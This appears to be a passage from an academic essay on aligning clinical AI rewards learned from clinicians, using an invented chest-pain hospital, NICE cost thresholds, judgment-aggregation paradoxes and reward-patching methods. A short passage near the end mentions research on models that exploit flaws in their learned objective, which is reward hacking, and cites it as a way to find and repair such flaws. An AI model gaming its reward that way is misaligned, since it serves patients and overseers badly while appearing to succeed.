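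LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats serving one group at another's expense as a separate way for an AI system to go wrong. This can happen even when the developer has specified the objective well and made the system easy to inspect. The design of a learning method can determine which group the system serves without anyone noticing. Singh and colleagues treat the clinician as the teacher and the AI system as the student, and aim for recommendations that clinicians no longer need to override. A low override rate would show that clinicians agreed with the system, but patients might still object.

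It also matters whether people answer before or after they know their situation. Suppose a disease strikes one person in 1,000, and a drug that costs £100,000 gives each patient one extra year in full health. Funding the drug costs £100 per person. Before anyone falls ill, that £100 buys each person a one-in-1,000 chance of an extra year, or about nine hours of healthy life on average. If the health service can gain a QALY elsewhere for £30,000, the same £100 would buy about 29 hours, so at that point everyone has good reason to refuse the drug. Once they know who is ill, that person can gain a whole year for her £100 and has an equally good reason to want it.

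People can judge a rule differently from a single case, even when their own health is not at stake. Metlay's survey shows this fairly clearly, because the doctors were not the patient in either question and knew about resistance throughout. A single prescription adds almost nothing to resistance, so a doctor can support the rule and still think each exception is harmless. Because a reward-maximising system repeats each exception for every similar patient, its designers should treat even a verdict on one case as a proposal for a rule. However, this shift between cases and rules does not always occur, and experiments comparing recommendations for one patient with recommendations for a group have had conflicting results.

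Finally, the publicity test depends on reasons, while a vote by patients or clinicians can record preferences alone. The recent increase in NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold shows how the two can disagree. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that the range rose from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY for medicines under consideration from April 2026. NICE therefore expects to recommend three to five more medicines or uses a year, and patients who need them will presumably be pleased.

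But NICE said the new limit was meant to support the life sciences sector and the wider economy. A patient who loses another service because the money went to the new medicines could fairly ask what this has to do with meeting patients' needs. The government might answer that a stronger economy pays for better health care, but it would have to show that the gain was likely to reach patients. If the government had raised the limit because research showed that other NHS spending produced less health per pound than people had thought, the same figures would have a much better chance of passing.

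The way the government took control of the limit raises a further difficulty. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) describes a consultation on letting ministers set the limit and on ending NICE's duty to consult about the resulting changes to its methods. Of 203 respondents, 76% opposed ending the duty, though this doesn't measure public opinion because respondents chose to take part and many represented organisations. The government went ahead, arguing that the limit was a matter of public policy and so should be decided by elected ministers. Elections hold ministers to account, but they are a slow and imprecise form of appeal for someone who has just lost a treatment.

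### One right test, or a test for each kind of component

Some people would conclude that one test is right and the others are biased. An argument from Dao and colleagues favours the veil test. They hold that public attitudes are good evidence about ethics only insofar as people are informed and impartial. In their survey, support for putting society first rose when participants learned about antibiotic resistance and when they considered someone else's doctor. On this view, a sick patient's demand for antibiotics is a distortion that the veil removes.

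The argument is persuasive for antibiotics, because the people who will catch resistant infections are not in the consulting room. It is less persuasive as a general theory, because patients may have good reason to want a doctor who puts them first, and an impartial observer could value that loyalty too. Choosing the veil test also doesn't settle the chest-pain case, since its supporters still have to decide between maximin and the average.

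One reason to favor the patient test is that the patient undergoes the treatment. This is why a hospital may not force anyone to stay overnight, but it does not entitle a patient to unlimited use of money or antibiotics that other people will need.

Another view is that each test suits a different kind of component. Patients would judge risks that fall mainly on themselves, and clinicians would judge whether an approval rule works on a busy ward. The veil test would apply when a decision mainly affects people who are absent, as with antibiotics. The publicity test would screen every component, because a bad reason is a problem no matter who is affected. This arrangement fits most of the verdicts in the table, and it seems more plausible than judging every component by one test alone.

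Its weakness is that someone has to classify each decision. Admitting a patient with chest pain involves a personal risk, a shared expense and protection for doctors. A hospital that wanted to keep its admission fees could classify the decision as personal and ask only frightened patients. The organiser should therefore decide which test applies, and publish the reason, before anyone sees the verdicts.

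The cost limit is the hardest influence to sort. One patient cannot have the drug because of the limit, and another would lose their clinic if its funding went to the drug. Both bear the risk themselves, and each can give a relevant reason for wanting the money.

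## Combining the verdicts and changing the reward

An engineer needs one instruction for each component, so when the tests give different verdicts, the hospital needs a rule for combining them. It should choose this rule, like the voting thresholds, before anyone sees the verdicts.

In the invented chest-pain hospital, the reward for admitting a low-risk patient had three terms: −0.6 for patient outcomes, +0.4 for liability and +0.3 for fees. The table compares the original reward with four edits to illustrate how much depends on the choice.

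| Edit | Total gap | Share admitted | A maximiser admits patients whose outcome term is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | 52% | −0.7 |
| Remove fees | −0.2 | 45% | −0.4 |
| Remove liability | −0.3 | 43% | −0.3 |
| Remove fees and halve liability | −0.4 | 40% | −0.2 |
| Remove both | −0.6 | 35% | 0 |

The shares come from the logistic formula with σ at 1, so they describe clinicians who act on the edited reward, or a system that imitates them. A maximiser that used only the average outcome term would make the same decision for every patient. A more useful system would estimate the term for each patient, and the last column shows the threshold it would apply. With both components removed, it would admit a patient only if the stay's estimated benefit to that patient exceeded its estimated harm.

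### Settling a split verdict

Suppose all four tests reject the fee, as they did for caesareans, but split over liability. The clinicians vote to keep it, and so does a cautious panel behind the veil of ignorance, because it wants the extra admissions. Patients vote to remove liability, which also fails the publicity test.

The most conservative rule removes a component only if all four tests reject it. The hospital then drops the fee, keeps liability and admits 45% of low-risk patients. This rule gives existing practice the benefit of the doubt, which is sensible for an old ward protocol that nobody fully understands. But harmful components may survive, because any group can block a change. If doctors who earn more from admissions voted to keep the fee, the hospital would go on admitting 52%.

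Majority rule removes a component if more than half of the tests reject it. The tests split two to two on liability, so it stays unless the hospital has agreed on a tie-break. If the veil panel had judged by the average, the vote would have been three to one for removing liability, and admissions would have fallen to 35%. Majority rule assumes that the tests are about equally trustworthy and make independent mistakes. But the clinicians, the patients and the veil panel may all read the same briefing, and one error in it could lead all three to the same wrong answer.

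A third option is to let the publicity test veto any component whose reason the hospital cannot defend openly. This removes both components, and the hospital admits 35%. The rule assumes that people owe one another acceptable reasons and that good results cannot make up for the lack of one. It can remove a useful influence because the reason for it is bad, as with the fear of litigation that led a doctor to find a treatable abscess.

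The hospital could also let the veil test lead on allocative components and the patient test on individual ones. Fees and liability are both allocative, so the veil test leads on both. The cautious veil panel keeps liability, and the hospital admits 45%. The risk is that the hospital could classify components to suit itself. If it called its fee an operational matter for its managers, who want to keep it, and liability a personal matter for patients, it would remove only liability, admit 43% and still earn money from the admissions.

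The last rule treats the split as uncertainty about which test is right. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) argues that when moral views measure the merit of each option on comparable scales, people should choose the option with the highest expected merit. They calculate it by weighting each view by their confidence in it. Here the clinicians and the veil panel set the liability term at +0.4, while the patients and the publicity test set it at 0. With equal confidence in all four tests, the result is

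0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.2

The engineer therefore removes the fee, halves liability, and the hospital admits 40%.

Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* lists three problems for this kind of calculation: limited scope, comparisons between theories, and "swamping". A hospital would face all three. The publicity test passes or fails a reason and doesn't naturally produce a number. One unit on the clinicians' scale may not equal one unit on the patients'. And a view with very large numbers can swamp the others. Suppose the hospital had 90% confidence in tests that set liability at +0.4, and 10% in a test that counted each admission for the hospital's own protection as a wrong of −10. The average would be −0.64, so the view the hospital thought unlikely would determine the result.

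Makins proposes asking how much one would want an option if a given theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it. An organiser could put that question to one panel and get all the answers on a single scale. Other philosophers would avoid comparing values across theories by having delegates for each theory bargain in an imagined parliament, with seats in proportion to people's confidence in the theory. Hospitals have little precedent to follow. Van de Poel (2025) observes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that research on when people may impose risks on others has neglected uncertainty about moral theories.

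For fees and liability, the publicity veto looks like the best of the five rules because its typical mistake can be repaired. If removing liability causes doctors to miss too many heart attacks, the hospital can openly give missed heart attacks more weight in the outcome term. When the unanimity rule leaves a harmful component in place, the mistake is harder to notice because nothing has changed.

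### When majorities contradict each other

Even if everyone accepts majority voting, the result can depend on which question is put to the vote. Suppose the hospital keeps a component only if it can state the reason publicly and the benefits exceed the burdens. Three panels each judge both conditions.

| Panel | The reason can be stated publicly | The benefits exceed the burdens | Keep the component |
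|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patients | Yes | No | No |
| Members of the insurance scheme | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each panel's answers are consistent. Taken together, though, the panels accept both conditions and reject a component that meets them.

The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described the same pattern in courts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces similar problems to Poisson in 1837. In the court version, three judges consider whether a contract forbade an action and whether the defendant did it. The defendant is liable only if both are true. On each question, two of the three judges say yes, but only one judge says yes to both.

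The organiser has two obvious procedures. In *premise-based* voting, the panels vote on each condition and the organiser works out the result, which here is to keep the component. In *conclusion-based* voting, the panels vote only on whether to keep the component, and here the result is to remove it.

Changing the voting rule will not remove the difficulty. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, explains a theorem that he and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 about questions linked in this way. They showed that no rule can meet all four of these conditions: accepting every consistent set of answers a voter might give, always returning a complete and consistent set for the group, treating all voters alike, and deciding every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question.

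Each practical procedure has a drawback. Premise-based voting ignores the panels' direct opinions on whether to keep the component, and conclusion-based voting leaves the reasons undecided. A unanimity rule avoids contradictions but can leave everything undecided. It would do so here, because the three panels do not all agree on anything in the table.

This problem can be common in large groups. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* considers voters who each have between a 50% and a 71% chance of accepting each of two conditions, independently of one another. As the group grows, the chance that the two procedures disagree approaches certainty. If the chance of accepting each condition is 60%, the procedures disagree about 12% of the time with three voters and about 96% of the time with 101. A single large panel can therefore contradict itself even without the other two.

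The procedures also risk different errors. If panellists judge each condition correctly 65% of the time, each will recognise that a component meets both conditions only 42% of the time (0.65 squared), so a large panel that votes on the conclusion will nearly always remove such a component. The same panel would almost certainly get both conditions right if it voted on them separately. List notes that conclusion-based voting on such questions generally accepts fewer things that fail the conditions but rejects more that meet them.

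The advantage can reverse when people can tell that something is wrong but not what. In List's example, most members of a space agency's board recognise that a shuttle is unsafe but suspect different parts. No part gets a majority against it, so a vote on each part would declare the shuttle safe. Panellists might similarly distrust a reward component, some because of the reason for it and others because of its effects.

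Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, show that premise-based voting is always better for reaching the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion matters, conclusion-based voting is sometimes more reliable. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) extend their model and also favour premise-based voting, but warn that it is not always easy to put into practice.

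These results assume that a correct answer exists. That is plausible for much of the question about benefits and burdens, but less so for whether a reason is acceptable. Voting on the conditions also has a practical advantage over a single vote on removal, because it shows the engineer which problem to fix. If the reason is unacceptable, the hospital can look for a better one or delete the component. If the burdens are too great, the engineer can try a smaller weight.

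Voters can manipulate premise-based voting. The patients in the table accept the reason but want the component removed. If they pretend to reject the reason, the majority on that condition becomes "no" and the component is removed. List shows that if all voters care only about the outcome and vote tactically, premise-based voting gives the same result as conclusion-based voting. Asking the panels to explain their answers in public would make pretence riskier. The organiser could also have an independent reviewer judge the reason, and ask the panels only about benefits and burdens.

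If the two procedures still disagree, it seems best to publish both results and let the panels talk before they vote again. Discussion sometimes brings people's views close enough to remove the contradiction, but List cautions that it will not always.

### Editing the reward

The simplest edit is to set the component's weight to zero. This works when the reward is a sum of separate terms and the engineer estimates all the terms together before deleting one. If the engineer instead leaves out the liability data and estimates again, the outcome term would absorb liability's effect. The edit is therefore impossible without liability data.

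A reward can also be a neural network, in which no single weight corresponds to liability. The engineer can then leave the network unchanged and enter the same *reference value* of the institutional variable for every patient. For example, the engineer could specify that no patient can sue, or that an admission and a discharge pay the same. An intermediate value partly removes the influence. If the liability effect is proportional to the local rate of malpractice claims, entering half the current rate halves the effect. The method is unreliable when the reference value lies far outside the records. If patients could sue every hospital in the data, the network's output for a hospital that nobody can sue is an extrapolation and may be badly wrong.

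Another option is to move the component out of the reward and into a separate, visible constraint. Suppose a hospital's malpractice insurer requires a senior doctor to approve every discharge after chest pain. The software can recommend discharge on medical grounds and display the insurer's requirement beside the recommendation. Doctors can see where the requirement comes from, and the hospital can delete it when the insurer drops it.

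A strict constraint can also stop a system from doing anything useful. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared separate rules with local edits to a learned reward, using simulated robots. Their edits, called *patches*, leave the learned model as it is and reduce the reward near situations that a person or a program has flagged:

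new reward = old reward − λ·S(s)

Here S(s) rises from 0 to 1 as the state s gets closer to a flagged situation, and λ sets the strength of the reduction. The new reward cannot fall below zero.

In one task, a four-legged robot earned points for moving forward under limits on speed and tilt that its training examples often broke. The results differed sharply:

| Method | Share of violations | Task score |
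|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.4% | 2.89 |
| Patched reward | 80.2% | 5.22 |
| Strict rule, checked at every step | 1.9% | 0.20 |
| Graded rule, checked at every step | 1.6% | 1.72 |

The robot under the strict rule broke few limits because it barely moved. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the figures are exploratory. Patches did better in a second task, where eight robots shared a corridor. They cut collisions from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot, and the robots got more done than under separate rules for the same number of collisions. But when Malomgré and Simoens made the keep-right edit strong enough to get 96% compliance, none of their runs reached a 50% success rate.

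The same trade-off applies in hospitals, although they differ from robot corridors. A rule that no chest-pain patient may leave without a senior doctor's signature would prevent nearly every unapproved discharge, but it would also fill the ward every night that the senior doctor was busy. If the law requires the signature, the hospital has to accept the full ward. If the signature is only a preference, giving it a smaller weight in the reward may do less damage than a strict rule.

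One safeguard from the robot study would suit a hospital. Before accepting a patch, Malomgré and Simoens check it against examples of behaviour they want to preserve, and they reject or narrow any patch that lowers the reward for those examples. A hospital could keep a file of past patients whom everyone agrees it was right to admit, and test each patch on them. Patches can only lower a reward, so they could discourage needless admissions but could not directly restore the value of a good drug that doctors avoided because approval took too long.

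All these edits require a reward that engineers can inspect and change. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for learning the reward separately from the system that optimizes it, so that people can inspect and correct it offline. A hospital that uses a language model as an adviser may have no explicit reward to inspect. *IR³* (2026) proposes reconstructing the objective that such a model learned in training, then finding the features that lead it to exploit flaws in that objective, so that engineers can repair them. The same approach might reveal a preference for billable care, though it was designed to find a different fault.

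Finally, the engineer can set aside the clinicians' choices and relearn the reward from comparisons that exclude the component. Tan and colleagues did something similar for sepsis. They had a language model read the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays and score each patient's course from 1 (a sudden and perhaps avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). They then fitted a reward that gave higher totals to higher-scored courses, using the usual logistic formula to compare whole courses instead of single actions. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

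The new reward correlated more closely with days free of organ support than a reward based only on survival did (0.48 compared with 0.38), but slightly less closely with death (−0.57 compared with −0.64). A treatment receives no reward merely because doctors customarily give it, which should weaken the influence of institutional habits.

Those habits can still get back into the reward through the summaries. Tan and colleagues warn that the reward may inherit biases in how doctors document care, and doctors know that a lawyer may read what they write. The language model is also told that going home generally reflects good recovery, but that the destination alone should not decide the score. Where insurance determines who gets a place in a rehabilitation unit, it could therefore influence the score.

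For chest pain, an organiser could show a panel pairs of case histories with the bills and legal details removed, and ask which course of care was better for the patient. This would not help if the panellists had all learned the same defensive habit. It would also take a great many pairs to learn anything about a heart problem that affects two patients in 1,000.

### When liability carries a warning

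Any of these edits can harm patients if the component also contains information about their risk. Suppose doctors feel uneasy about 100 of every 1,000 low-risk patients because of something the records omit, such as a grey complexion. They also worry more about lawsuits from these patients, since a missed heart attack is more likely. The analyst estimates a liability term of +2.2 for these 100 patients and +0.2 for the other 900, an average of +0.4. But 2.0 of the 2.2 reflects the patients' medical risk.

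With the fee already removed, the hospital admits 83% of the patients who worry its doctors. If the engineer also deletes the liability component, that rate falls to 35%, the same as for everyone else. The correct edit would remove only 0.2 and leave the rate at 80%, but no one could tell this from the average.

An analyst can look for such cases with the method that Benac and colleagues developed for missing observations. The method fits a reward to the recorded data, freezes it, and then finds the smallest adjustments, patient by patient, that make the doctors' choices look near-optimal. If the patients who need large adjustments also have large liability terms, the doctors may have been reacting to something the database lacks. The analyst still has to ask the doctors whether the missing factor was medical or legal, and can also check whether doctors admit similar patients who have no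 right to sue.

The best remedy is to record the warning separately. If the admission form had a box for "looks unwell", the outcome term could include that information, and the engineer could delete the liability component without losing the warning. Until the hospital has such data, reducing the component is safer than removing it.

### Checks after the edit

Tan and colleagues think their system must be deployed silently, running on current patients without influencing their care, before it is used to treat anyone. A hospital could do the same with an edited reward and see which patients would get different recommendations.

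Any check of the edited reward should look at each group of patients separately, because an edit that is right on average can be wrong for every group. Suppose the fee term is +0.4 for insured patients, who make up three quarters of the total, and 0 for the rest, so that it averages +0.3. The hospital admits 55% of insured patients and 45% of uninsured ones. Removing the fee term correctly would bring both groups to 45%. An engineer who knew only the average might instead subtract 0.3 from the reward for admitting any patient. Admissions would then fall to 48% for insured patients and 38% for uninsured ones, so uninsured patients would lose care because of a fee they never brought in.

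Missed diagnoses are the most important outcome and the hardest to measure. In the veil example, two in every 1,000 low-risk patients had a heart problem that only a night in hospital would catch. If admissions fell evenly from 52% to 35%, the number of these problems the hospital missed would rise from 0.95 to about 1.3 per 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the hospital would need roughly 150,000 patients before the edit and as many after it. No single emergency department can wait to see that many, so hospitals would have to pool their figures. Meanwhile, a doctor should review every missed case to see whether the old reward would have favoured admission.

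Clinicians' overrides provide quicker feedback, but editing the reward does not change the law, so patients can still sue doctors who use the system. When the system recommends discharge, a doctor worried about being sued may admit the patient anyway. If the hospital adds that override to the training data as a medical disagreement, the liability component will return. The form for recording overrides should therefore offer "legal risk" as a reason, which is missing from the five types that Singh and colleagues proposed.

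Liability can also make doctors agree too readily. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, model a doctor who receives advice from an AI system that gives no explanation. A doctor who rejects correct advice bears the whole legal loss, while one who follows wrong advice may share it with the manufacturer. Let q be the doctor's share of the loss in the second case. A doctor who wanted only to minimise liability would follow the system whenever its chance of being right exceeded

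q/(1 + q)

If the doctor's share is one half, the system needs to be right only a third of the time. Wei and colleagues chose these payoffs for illustration, and a real court might treat a doctor who followed bad advice more harshly. Still, a low override rate is poor evidence that doctors think the advice is good. The hospital should also review a random sample of cases in which the doctor agreed with the system.

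Every edit also needs a date for retesting, and a change in malpractice law or in the hospital's contracts should bring that date forward. Suppose a new law abolishes lawsuits over missed heart attacks, and the hospital later re-estimates its reward from new records. Without the liability term, the total gap is −0.3 (−0.6 for outcomes and +0.3 for fees). If the engineer keeps subtracting the old 0.7 for fees and liability, the gap becomes −1.0 and admissions fall to 27%. The correct figure is still 35%, so the outdated liability correction would send home 8 more patients in every 100.
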